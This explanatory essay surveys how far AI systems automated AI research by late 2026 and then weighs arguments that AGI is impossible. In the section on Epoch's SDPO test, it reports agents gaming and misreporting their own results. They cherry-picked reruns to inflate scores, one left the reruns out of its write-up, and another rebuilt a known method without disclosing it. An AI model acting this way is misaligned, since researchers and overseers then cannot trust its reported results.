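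Framing a problem means working out what a vague goal requires. In July, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had post-trained a smaller model, Luna. Post-training is the later training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. The Decoder describes the prompt as "fairly underspecified", so Sol presumably settled many of the details itself. But Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) that OpenAI's 81-page technical document on the model doesn't mention this work, so outsiders can't tell how much help Sol had.

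Kirgis and colleagues have better evidence from their own experiment, in which agents worked on two research questions that human researchers had already spent months on. The agents got no hints about promising approaches, yet their first hypotheses resembled the ones the researchers had started with. AI can therefore do part of the framing by turning a question into ideas worth trying, though people still wrote the questions.

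### Searching for better algorithms

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in May 2025, can take over much of the design step if a computer can score the result. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes an evaluator, which is a second program that runs each candidate and gives it a score. AlphaEvolve then repeats a cycle:

1. It takes some of the better programs from its database and puts them in a prompt.
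2. A language model, a version of Gemini, proposes changes to the code.
3. The evaluator runs the changed program and scores it.
4. The system stores promising programs for later rounds, including some that differ from the current leaders.

Most of the proposals can be bad, because the evaluator discards them. The language model only has to make useful proposals often enough for the scores to keep rising.

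One of AlphaEvolve's results was a new method for multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Matrix multiplication takes up most of a neural network's computing time. The standard method for two 4 by 4 matrices takes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 by 2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. Applied to 4 by 4 matrices divided into 2 by 2 blocks, his method takes 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve improved a program that searches for such methods, and the program then found one that takes 48 when the matrices contain complex numbers.

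Google also used AlphaEvolve on its own systems, where it sped up an important operation in Gemini's training by 23% and shortened the whole training run by about 1%. This is a small case of a model helping to build its successor, though people chose the operation, wrote the original code and set speed as the goal.

Other systems change more of themselves. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Kirgis and colleagues include in their survey, coding agents rewrite their own code, and the system selects which versions to keep based on their scores on programming tests. However, parts of the search process stay fixed.

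### Discovering a learning rule

AlphaZero's designers decided that its network should learn from the result of each game and from its own search. In 2025 Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind automated this kind of decision with a system called DiscoRL. It discovers rules for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards instead of correct answers.

DiscoRL works in two loops. In the inner loop, agents play video games. Each agent's network gives probabilities for its possible actions and also makes predictions whose meaning the researchers did not define. A second network, the meta-network, takes in the agent's actions, predictions and rewards, and sets targets for the agent's outputs. Gradient descent then moves the outputs towards those targets.

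The outer loop changes the rule itself. The meta-network has its own parameters, η, and J is the total reward that agents earn after learning from its targets. The training program moves these parameters in the direction that raises J:

η ← η + β × ∂J/∂η

Here β is the step size. The method is the same as gradient descent, except that it raises a reward instead of lowering an error.

The rule that DiscoRL discovered on 57 Atari games beat every existing rule on those games. It also beat several leading human-designed rules on games that played no part in the discovery, so it hadn't simply learned tricks for Atari. The researchers found that some of the extra predictions anticipated important events, such as a large reward, although nobody had told the network to look for them.

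People still picked the games and therefore the rewards, designed both networks, and decided that an agent would learn by moving its outputs towards targets. They also defined one of the agent's predictions in the conventional way, as an estimate of how much reward each action would bring. Roitblat lists the method of adjusting parameters as a human contribution. DiscoRL moves part of that work to the machine, but people supply the procedure it uses to find the method.

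### Inventing a training method

AlphaEvolve and DiscoRL improve by making a great many attempts, each scored automatically. Someone inventing a way to train LLMs can make far fewer attempts, because each one requires a training run, so the ideas have to be better.

Epoch AI tested whether agents could come up with such an idea. Owen and Bye (2026) describe the test in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* The target was a method that human researchers had published recently, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the paper. Each got 3,000 hours of computing on graphics chips, a strong existing method to beat and no internet access. Epoch measured how much of SDPO's improvement each agent managed:

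share of the gain = (agent's score − existing method's score) / (SDPO's score − existing method's score)

On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the gain, but it made training much slower. The share fell to 15% when Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times and excluded improvements that broke the terms of the task. Sol seems to have achieved even this by copying earlier methods it had access to. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

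Both agents exaggerated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs, whose scores vary by chance, and reported the better ones. Suppose a new method is no better than the old one, and its scores have a standard deviation of 1 point. A single run will show no gain on average, but the best of ten will show a gain of about 1.5 points. The agents' records show that both knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and Sol didn't mention its reruns in its write-up. A person would therefore have to check any result the agents reported.

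Newer models had probably read the SDPO paper in training, so the test could show only whether they could carry out the method, not whether they would have invented it. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without saying so. Fable 5.1 also tried to build it but gave up after several experiments went badly. Neither matched the original paper's results, so the agents had trouble carrying out the method as well as coming up with it.

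The comparison sets a high bar for the agents because SDPO succeeded well enough to be published, and most ideas that researchers try don't. A typical human researcher with the same computing budget might not have matched it either. Epoch has also tested only one human method so far, so the 15% figure applies to one problem, not to research in general.

### Writing code and running experiments

AI has taken over more of the programming than of any earlier step, though people still guide most of it. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. A person can be essential to a change without typing any of the final code, for example by describing the change, rejecting the first version and asking for a different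 approach.

OpenAI reports a similar pattern. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Between February and August, when agents succeeded at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, people had to step in at least once in over half of cases. The agents' success also varied by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they succeeded at 79% of the checks on training runs that OpenAI's researchers gave them but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model.

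Agents are particularly good at getting experiments to run. Several OpenAI teams have held regular sessions to help researchers with broken experiments, but attendance has fallen and one team has stopped holding them. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, four rented machines kept crashing because a system folder was missing, and the agent found and fixed the problem. The agents ran hundreds of experiments, and people stepped in only for practical matters, such as a bug in the harness and a deadline extension. Before the experiment, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

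### Judging results

Kirgis and colleagues wanted to know whether agents could produce research worth publishing. AI-written papers had already passed peer review, but reviewers' decisions are a weak test. When the AI conference NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees, the committees disagreed about roughly a quarter of them. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the ones that are accepted.

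Kirgis and colleagues used what they call shadow evaluations. They took the central questions from two unpublished papers, gave each question to an agent and had researchers who had written the original papers review the result. One question was about the personas that LLMs adopt and how to control them. The other was how a model for tabular data could detect that new data differ from its usual data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and a separate budget for experiments.

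The reviewers gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. David Africa, who reviewed the paper on personas, called its methods "bizarre, and hard to understand". Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the other, objected that it tried a few signals, found that they failed and concluded that no useful signal existed.

The agents went wrong mainly in interpreting their results. They started with ambitious hypotheses, tested them on small or artificial datasets and dropped them when the first results were poor. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, although they could see how much was left.

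Yet the agents had noticed many of the faults. Each could send its draft to a copy of the model that acted as a reviewer, and in about fifteen rounds this reviewer never recommended acceptance. Its criticisms overlapped heavily with what Africa and Nguyen later wrote. But it mixed serious faults with trivial ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach, whereas a good researcher who learned that an experiment couldn't answer the question would design another.

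Kirgis and colleagues suggest that if an AI reviewer can tell good research from bad, developers could improve agents by training them to satisfy it, much as they train models on human ratings. But both papers were bad, so the study can't show whether the reviewer would have recognised a good one.

The evidence covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The team repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different harness and saw nearly all the same failures, so the harness probably didn't cause them. Both models are older than the best ones of late 2026.

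### Is AI research speeding up?

If machines were doing a large part of their builders' work, AI should be improving faster. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks between August and October looking for this effect at Anthropic. Its main estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*, 2026). METR also tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Together, these figures imply that AI assistance alone would have raised the pace to about 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.7 times the earlier rate.

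The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if one includes models from other companies. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

A rule from computing called Amdahl's law helps to relate such a speed-up to the share of work that machines do. If AI makes a fraction f of the work s times faster and leaves the rest as it was, then

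overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Under Amdahl's law, making half of the work a hundred times faster makes the whole job only 1.98 times faster, because the other half takes as long as before. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) uses this law to argue that one slow step could hold back the whole process.

The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, with tasks weighted by how long they would take people. To count as leading a task, Claude had to complete most of it from a broad prompt while a person supervised. Even if that 26% took no time, the speed-up would be 1/0.74, or about 1.35. METR's higher estimate may mean that Claude also speeds up much of the work that people lead, or that benchmark scores don't rise in proportion to the work done. Anthropic's index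 relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

Google DeepMind's evidence is less consistent. In the same October report that gave the 88% figure, the lab said it had seen no significant speed-up from AI. Its internal index of model ability had risen steadily, and the lab attributed one new model's unusually high score to more computing power and investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Gemini's development, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

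"Recursive self-improvement" often refers to an AI system designing its successor without human help. In this case it meant AI systems helping scientists to design, train and debug the next ones, and Kavukcuoglu had said days earlier that the full version was still far off. Those remarks are compatible with people steering 88% of code changes. They are harder to reconcile with the finding of no significant speed-up, unless something changed within a few weeks. The October report is the better guide to how much AI had accelerated the lab's work by then, because it is based on measurements, while press accounts of the interview give no figures.

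### Insight and the mathematics of 2026

Machines have done far better at finding mathematical ideas than at finding ideas for AI research. This is relevant to Roitblat's 2025 claim that the models of the time couldn't solve an insight problem with no known answer. He used an example from Craig Kaplan and Herbert Simon, in which a person looking for a diamond in a huge dark room can feel around on the floor, or give that up and look for the light switch. He wrote that a model could do either but couldn't switch from one to the other unless its designers had built in both strategies.

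On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it solved or made progress on about 9% of them. Most problems got a single prompt, which left little room for people to supply the insight themselves, and nobody could have designed a separate strategy for each of thousands of problems from different fields.

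Some of the 4,000 problems may have needed only a known technique that nobody had bothered to apply. That is much less likely for a problem that experts had worked on for decades, such as finding the fastest way to build a minimum spanning tree, which is the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. Suppose cables between four towns have these costs:

- A to B: 1
- B to C: 2
- A to C: 3
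- C to D: 4
- B to D: 5

The simplest method adds cables from cheapest to most expensive, skipping any that would close a loop. It takes A–B and B–C, skips A–C because those towns are already connected, and takes C–D, for a total cost of 7. This gives the right answer, but doubling the length of a long list more than doubles the time needed to sort it. Researchers wanted a linear-time method, in which doubling the number of possible cables would only about double the work. They had one by 1995, but it relied on random choices. In 2000 Bernard Chazelle came extremely close to linear time without using random choices.

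Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song closed the gap in a paper they posted on 23 November 2026. They wrote that the paper's main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", namely GPT-6.2 Astra, with "minimal human intellectual intervention". They verified and simplified the algorithm and clarified the explanation.

| Part of the work | OpenAI's manuscripts | The spanning-tree paper |
|---|---|---|
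| Choosing the problem | People, who supplied about 4,000 | People, since the problem was famous before LLMs existed |
| Finding the ideas | The model | The model, by the human authors' account |
| Checking the result | People, with computer-checkable proofs for about 45% of the papers | The three human authors |

These results show that models can find new ideas for problems without known answers. Roitblat thought this required inventions that nobody had made. He may have been right about the models of 2025, which he was writing about, but developers got past that limit within about a year, apparently without abandoning language models.

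Roitblat could still object that mathematics suits machines unusually well, because a proof has a clear test of success. This lets developers train a model on huge numbers of problems and reward only the right answers. There is no such test for whether a new way of training LLMs is important.

People also still have to check the work, even in mathematics. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after publishing them because a sign error had undermined one argument and work that depended on it. OpenAI also revised fourteen others. A computer-checked proof is free of such errors, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended problem. More than half of the manuscripts had no computer-checked proof, so people had to read them.

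### A limit that moves

By late 2026, people still contribute to every step of AI research, but they contribute very different amounts to each.

| Step | What machines do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing | Pick many of the individual experiments | Set the goals and priorities |
| Framing | Turn a question into hypotheses | Write the question and usually the test of success |
| Designing | Improve algorithms and learning rules that a computer can score | Supply many of the most important ideas |
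| Coding | Write most of the code at leading companies | Steer most of the changes, at least at Google DeepMind |
| Experimenting | Launch, monitor and repair runs | Set budgets and step in when long tasks go wrong |
| Judging | Find many of the faults in a piece of work | Decide which faults matter and whether the result is worth having |

OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without anyone stepping in, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers may also have become better at choosing which tasks to delegate, so better agents probably account for only part of the increase.

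AI has even started to contribute research ideas. OpenAI interviewed its researchers about a sample of the ideas behind its recent models. The researchers credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for the first stage of training GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later. They still complained about the agents' research judgement, but one researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

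Some forecasters extend these trends in a straight line. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Benjamin Todd's projection that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and that near-full automation is plausible by the end of that year. The trend could easily slow before then, because the tasks agents can already do are the easier ones to hand over. OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks to take up more of its researchers' time and become the main bottleneck. The most likely bottleneck is judging open-ended research, because the failures there were worst and nobody yet has a reliable score to train on.

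That makes judgement the hardest part to hand over, but none of these studies gives a reason why machines could never learn it. People learn judgement mostly from colleagues who tell them what is wrong with their work. An AI reviewer that found many of the same faults as the experts already has some of this skill.

People may keep the job of setting goals whether or not machines could do it. Each system in these experiments worked towards a goal people had chosen, such as fewer multiplications or a proof of a particular theorem. When OpenAI's staff decide whether to release a model, they aren't making up for something the model can't do. A company's owners also decide what its employees should work towards, and this doesn't show that the employees lack general intelligence.

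## Is there a proof that machines cannot reach general intelligence?

AI took over more of its developers' work during 2026, but that trend doesn't rule out a permanent limit that the models haven't reached yet. A mathematical proof could establish such a limit. Mathematicians have proved that computers can't do certain things, whatever their speed or memory.

The best-known example is the halting problem. Suppose a checker, H, could always predict correctly whether a program will eventually stop or run forever. Someone could then write a program, D, that runs H on D itself and does the opposite of what H predicts, running forever if H predicts that D will stop and stopping if H predicts that D will run forever. H is wrong about D either way, so no such checker can exist.

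This proof doesn't depend on current technology or know-how. Several writers claim to have shown something similar about AGI.

### No model, no machine

The engineer Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that AGI is mathematically impossible. They first made the case about conversation, in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019). They widened it in a book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, whose second edition came out in 2025, and answered their critics in October 2026 in *Why machines will still not rule the world*. In a review of the book, Saba (2022) called it perhaps the strongest argument ever made against AGI. It has four premises:

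1. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings.
2. No mathematical model can capture such a system well enough to reproduce its behaviour.
3. Computers can only run mathematical models.
4. A machine could match human intelligence only by reproducing the system that produces it.

If all four are true, no computer can be generally intelligent.

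The weather and a living body are "complex" in the technical sense used here because they constantly exchange energy with their surroundings, their parts and boundaries change, and their behaviour depends on context and history. A mechanical clock isn't complex in this sense, even if it has hundreds of parts, because engineers can write equations for how it runs. Landgrebe and Smith don't claim that the mind is more than physical. They say faster computers wouldn't help because we would still lack the model to run on them.

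### A gamble that ruins most players

The argument's main mathematical claim is that complex systems are non-ergodic. In an ergodic process, the average over one long history equals the average over many parallel histories. For example, one person who rolls a die a thousand times will average about 3.5, and so will a thousand people who each roll once.

Landgrebe and Smith take an example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a player's wealth is multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The expected factor per round is

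(1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05

which suggests growth of 5% a round. But a player who wins half the time has a long-run factor per round of

√(1.5 × 0.6) = √0.9 ≈ 0.949

and so loses about 5% a round. If everyone starts with $100 and plays 100 rounds, the expected wealth is about $13,150, but the typical player has about 52 cents. Only about 14% of players finish ahead. A few enormous winners account for the high average.

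Landgrebe and Smith connect this to how machines learn. Training looks for a model f with a low average error on n examples:

average error = (1/n) × Σ error(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

This figure predicts future errors well only if future examples come from the same distribution as the training examples. A spam filter trained on last year's email may miss this year's spam because spammers have changed their methods. Landgrebe and Smith hold that human life always changes in this way, so no training set can be an adequate sample of it.

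The gamble doesn't support that conclusion. A player's wealth is non-ergodic, but the rule behind it is simple and never changes. Someone who watched a few hundred rounds could estimate the two factors and their probabilities, then calculate both averages correctly. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the example doesn't generalise to real complex systems. The spam filter fails because the rules have changed, and a process can be non-ergodic even if its rules stay the same.

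When rules change, as they do in real life, low error in training no longer guarantees good performance. But the lack of a guarantee doesn't prove that a system will fail. People have no guarantee either, because they also learn from a past that differs from the future, yet Landgrebe and Smith define intelligence as the brain's ability to respond well to non-ergodic processes without preparation.

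The philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023) presses this point in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*. He doubts that people cope with hurricanes or stock-market crashes in any strong sense. They get by with flawed approximations, and their best tools for hurricanes are computer models. Either flawed approximations are enough for coping, in which case machines can cope too, or people can't cope either and AGI doesn't require it.

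The evidence on how AI handles unfamiliar situations is mixed. Language models made far more illegal chess moves when the pieces stood in unusual places, which fits Landgrebe and Smith's view. But AI systems have also solved hidden ARC-AGI puzzles whose rules nobody gave them. LLMs also routinely answer questions that nobody has worded in quite the same way before, so Landgrebe and Smith's prediction that machines will fail on "token sequences that are absent from their training material" is already false if taken literally.

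### Does a general system have to copy a brain?

The fourth premise is the weakest. William Rapaport, a computer scientist and colleague of Smith's at the University at Buffalo, points out that AI researchers want something that does what intelligence does, even if it doesn't work as a brain does. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), he distinguishes simulating a person's behaviour, which means producing the same outputs by any method, from emulating it, which means going through the same internal steps. An AGI would only have to perform somewhere within the range of human intelligence, and simulation might be enough for that.

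Simon makes a similar distinction with storms. It may be impossible to predict exactly where a particular hurricane will reach land, but scientists can build models that behave as hurricanes generally do. Perfectly copying one person's mind would be like making the exact forecast, whereas AGI only requires a system of the same general type as a human mind.

Landgrebe and Smith could make the weaker claim that intelligence requires a complex system, though not necessarily a copy of ours. Simon replies that computers can run complex systems. Gradient descent, for example, is non-ergodic, because a network can get stuck with different parameters depending on where training starts.

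Rapaport also objects to the second premise, because "cannot" could mean either that nobody currently knows how to model complex systems or that no method of modelling them could ever exist. Only the second would make AGI impossible, but Rapaport finds that the book mostly supports the first. The book concedes that mathematicians will discover new types of model, but it cites the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg to argue that leaders in the field have ruled out the kind of revolution AGI would need. Their opinion deserves respect, but it isn't a proof like the one showing that the halting problem is unsolvable.

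The argument may also be circular. Landgrebe and Smith come close to defining complex systems as systems that nobody can model well enough to predict. If they do define them that way, they still have to show that the abilities needed for general intelligence come only from such systems. Stefan Thurner and colleagues, the specialists they cite for the definition, write that complex systems are "algorithmic".

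The book also sets the standard too high in places, such as when it requires self-driving cars to have the kind of reliability that a mathematical proof provides. Human drivers don't have that, and Waymo's cars crash less often than they do, although nobody has proved the cars safe.

### Can a computer simulate anything physical?

Defenders of AGI have their own mathematics. The universal approximation theorem, which George Cybenko and others proved around 1989, concerns networks with one layer of units between input and output. With enough units, such a network can come as close as anyone likes to any continuous function f, as long as the inputs stay within fixed bounds. If g is the network's function, then for any error ε > 0 there are parameters that give

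|f(x) − g(x)| < ε for every allowed x

If intelligent behaviour is a function from what a person perceives to what they do, some network can approximate it.

Landgrebe and Smith answer that the theorem doesn't show that training will ever find the right parameters. They are right, so the theorem can't prove that AGI is achievable. They add that it covers only fixed functions on bounded inputs, while the world keeps changing. That objection is weaker, because a fixed function can take the history so far as part of its input. For example, an LLM with unchanging parameters can answer the same question differently depending on the earlier conversation.

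The other argument comes from physics. According to the Church–Turing thesis of 1936, a computer can calculate anything a person could calculate by following a mechanical procedure. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed a stronger version, now called the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle. It holds that a universal computer, which for Deutsch meant a quantum computer, can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. The brain is a finite physical system, so by this principle a computer could simulate it.

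Landgrebe and Smith make three replies. First, the principle is an unproved conjecture about physics. Second, a simulation would need the brain's equations and its exact starting state, covering roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and their surroundings, and nobody could measure all that. Third, even a perfect simulation would reproduce only one possible history of one brain and wouldn't predict an open environment.

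The first reply is correct, and the second is a good reason not to expect anyone to build AGI by scanning a brain particle by particle. But they add that they don't claim a brain's dynamics would be uncomputable if someone knew them. The obstacle is then getting the model, which blocks AGI only if a machine needs that particular model. The third reply requires too much of a simulation. A person also follows a single history and can't predict an open environment, and a simulation that coped as well as that person would be generally intelligent.

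### Benchmarks and conversation

Landgrebe and Smith think their opponents turn to test scores because theory doesn't support their position. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems on which leading models scored nearly 80%. OpenAI stopped reporting it in February 2026 after examining 138 problems that a strong model kept failing. It found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. Some models could also reproduce the reference solutions from memory. On SWE-bench Pro, which used private code to prevent this, leading models scored only about 23% at first, though its tasks were also longer and harder.

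Memorised solutions make a model look better than it is, while a test that rejects correct work makes it look worse. Landgrebe and Smith cite Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They also concede that a bad test can't show that an ability is absent, and that the audits shouldn't be treated as evidence that AGI is impossible.

An earlier prediction by Landgrebe and Smith has fared badly. In 2019, they argued that AGI requires the ability to converse as people do, and that no program could have this ability. They reasoned that dialogue doesn't fit any known type of mathematical model, varies too much for there ever to be enough training data, and leaves much of its meaning unstated. They wrote that no program, from ELIZA to Siri and Alexa, had come close.

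Six years later, GPT-4.5 often passed for a person in short text chats. This falls short of Landgrebe and Smith's standard, mastery of dialogue in its "full generality", and they had already rejected Turing's original test as a criterion. Spoken conversation is also harder. Fjelland (2024), in *Computers will not acquire general intelligence*, repeats their example that how long to pause depends on whether one is at a memorial dinner or a cocktail party. But their 2019 paper also required a machine to discuss an open-ended range of topics without special effort from the user, and LLMs now do this in text despite the supposed mathematical barriers.

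### Is human behaviour too hard to learn?

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) give a more rigorous proof of a more modest claim. They accept that human thinking may be a form of computation, so that AGI is possible in principle, but argue that building it by machine learning is intractable, meaning that it would take an impossible amount of time.

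Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, n. At n = 100, a method that needs n³ steps takes a million steps, while one that needs 2ⁿ takes about 1.3 × 10³⁰, which would take a computer doing a billion steps a second about 40 trillion years.

The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works in better conditions than any real one. Ingenia has perfect data and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. The data are pairs (s, b), where s is a situation and b is something a person might do in it. They come from a distribution D. Ingenia has to find a program A, small enough to fit in the available memory, such that

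P(A(s) is in Bₛ) ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n)

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours, Bₛ is the set of those that people might show in situation s, and n is the length of the situation's description. The fraction is the chance that a behaviour picked at random from B is one that people might show in s. The margin ε can be tiny, as long as it shrinks no faster than some power of 1/n. Ingenia's method doesn't have to succeed every time.

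Van Rooij and colleagues use another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, to show that this is still intractable. The input consists of strings of 0s and 1s, with each string labelled 0 or 1. It is guaranteed that either some small program predicts every label or no small program does noticeably better than guessing, and the task is to find out which. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this task is intractable, given widely believed but unproved assumptions of the same kind as P ≠ NP.

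Suppose Ingenia had a fast method. Anyone could run it on the labelled strings, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours. If it produced a program that beat guessing on new strings, the answer would be "perfect", and if it kept failing, the answer would be "chance". That would solve an intractable problem quickly, so Ingenia can't have one.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", wrong in exponentially many situations. They say that if a system seems very human, nobody has tested it hard enough.

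The flaw is in the step from labelled strings to human behaviour. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, notes that the strings in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from almost any source, including a code designed to hide every pattern. The proof therefore works only if Ingenia's method can learn from any such source. Human behaviour is far more orderly; people's chess moves, for instance, follow the rules of chess. The proof doesn't exclude a method that learns human behaviour but fails on the codes.

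Guerzhoy shows the problem by putting a different task into the same proof. Nothing in the mathematics refers to people, so the argument would equally show that no program can learn to classify the photographs in the ImageNet collection, which a neural network did in 2012. It would even show that no program can learn to tell bright images from dark ones. School timetabling is also intractable in general, yet schools produce timetables every year because they don't face the hardest possible cases.

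Someone might repair the proof by finding a part of human behaviour that no method can learn, but Guerzhoy says they would also have to show that this part is interesting in itself. For example, if a person encrypts a message with a secret key, no learner could predict the result. Another person couldn't predict it either, so failing at this wouldn't make a machine less general than people. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that human behaviour can be learned.

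The theorem also assumes that the goal is to behave like people. AGI has to handle the tasks that people handle, but it doesn't have to do them the way people do. AlphaZero, for example, learned chess without studying any human games.

### Gödel's theorem

In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that a theorem by Kurt Gödel shows that minds aren't machines. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in books published in 1989 and 1994.

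The theorem is about formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules that a program could use to list theorems one by one. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. Gödel showed that for any consistent system F that includes basic arithmetic, one can construct a sentence G that amounts to "F cannot prove G". If F could prove G, it could also prove that it had done so, which contradicts G, so F would be inconsistent. Since F is consistent, it cannot prove G, and G is therefore true.

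Lucas and Penrose reason roughly as follows:

- A machine that does mathematics is equivalent to some formal system F, so it can't prove its own sentence G.
- A human mathematician can see that G is true.
- Therefore, the mathematician isn't equivalent to any such machine.

The standard reply is that the mathematician has shown only that G is true if F is consistent, which F can also prove. To go further and conclude that G is true, the mathematician would have to know that F is consistent. That may be easy for a short list of axioms, but here F would have to contain everything the mathematician's mind could ever prove, and nobody could read through such a system, let alone check it.

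No one knows that people are consistent, either. Gottlob Frege spent years building a logical foundation for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it. Penrose answers that mathematicians can correct such mistakes, and that only their settled conclusions matter. But he would still need to know that those conclusions are consistent. In 1967 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf drew a weaker conclusion from Gödel's theorem, that if a person is a machine, they can't know which one.

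Machines don't have to be consistent either. An LLM can guess, make mistakes and correct them, as a person does. Gödel's theorem limits what a machine can prove if it never makes an error, but people make errors too. The theorem also hasn't prevented AI from proving results that human mathematicians had tried for decades to prove.

### New uses for an engine block

The argument from biology starts with the many uses of ordinary objects. A screwdriver turns screws, but it can also open a tin of paint, wedge a door or scrape putty off a window. An engine block can serve as a paperweight or crack coconuts. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, call such possible uses affordances, a term from psychology for what a creature with goals can do with its surroundings.

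Roli and colleagues think general intelligence requires finding new affordances, or possible uses of objects, as when someone stops a leaking ceiling with a cork, a waxed rag and tape. They argue that nobody could list all the uses of an object in advance, and that one use doesn't follow logically from another. For example, the fact that an engine block can hold down paper doesn't imply that it can crack coconuts. They say an algorithm can only rearrange the objects and properties its designers have defined, so it can't find a use that wasn't already implicit in them.

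They apply this to a robot that has to open a coconut with only an engine block. The robot could bump into the block at random and register that the block is hard and sharp, but it would have no way of knowing that hardness matters and that pushing the block to the left doesn't. If success takes several steps, the robot might get no sign of progress until the last one.

Living things can do better, in their view, because they have goals of their own. An organism continually rebuilds itself, and things are good or bad for it when they help or hinder that rebuilding. Nothing is good or bad for an algorithm in this way. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, bases his case against artificial agents on the same difference. He still held this view in July 2026, when he told the podcast Brain Inspired that machines cannot judge which problems are relevant.

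But a program doesn't need a list of everything it might produce. Nobody could list every English sentence, yet a program with a vocabulary and some rules can produce sentences that nobody has written before. Similarly, a program that represents the shape, weight and hardness of objects could work out that the corner of an engine block would break a coconut shell, even if no programmer had thought of it.

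Roli and colleagues accept that a program could find this use if it had the right facts about hardness, corners and coconuts, but they would not count the use as new because it was implicit in those facts. By that standard, it isn't clear that people find anything new either. Someone who cracks a coconut on an engine block also relies on knowing that hard corners break shells. To distinguish people from machines, Roli and colleagues need to show that people do something no computation could do, and the fact that no list is complete doesn't show this.

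They also consider the objection that deep learning finds patterns nobody specified. They reply that designers still choose the data and the measure of success. This repeats the dependence claim, which doesn't imply that no machine could ever make those choices.

*How Organisms Come to Know the World* makes some claims about machines that are too strong. It says that an AI system's outputs depend entirely on its inputs, with nothing coming from its own history. In *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World*, a LessWrong discussion, a commenter replies that an LLM's parameters are a record of its training, and that the text it is working with is a shorter record. This answers the claim about history, but not the claim that organisms build themselves.

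*Emergence of Organisms*, a 2020 paper, gives an example that also suggests living matter may not be necessary. A floor-sweeping robot accidentally gets a dent that fits bumps near its charging sockets, so it can recharge faster. If robots could pass on such changes, selection would spread the dent even though nobody designed it. Roli and colleagues dismiss a robot's discoveries as blind luck, but evolution depended on lucky accidents too.

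They allow that computers may achieve "quite impressive and general abilities", and they rule out AGI only within the current algorithmic approach. Robots built from living cells might get around this limit.

### Bodies and skill

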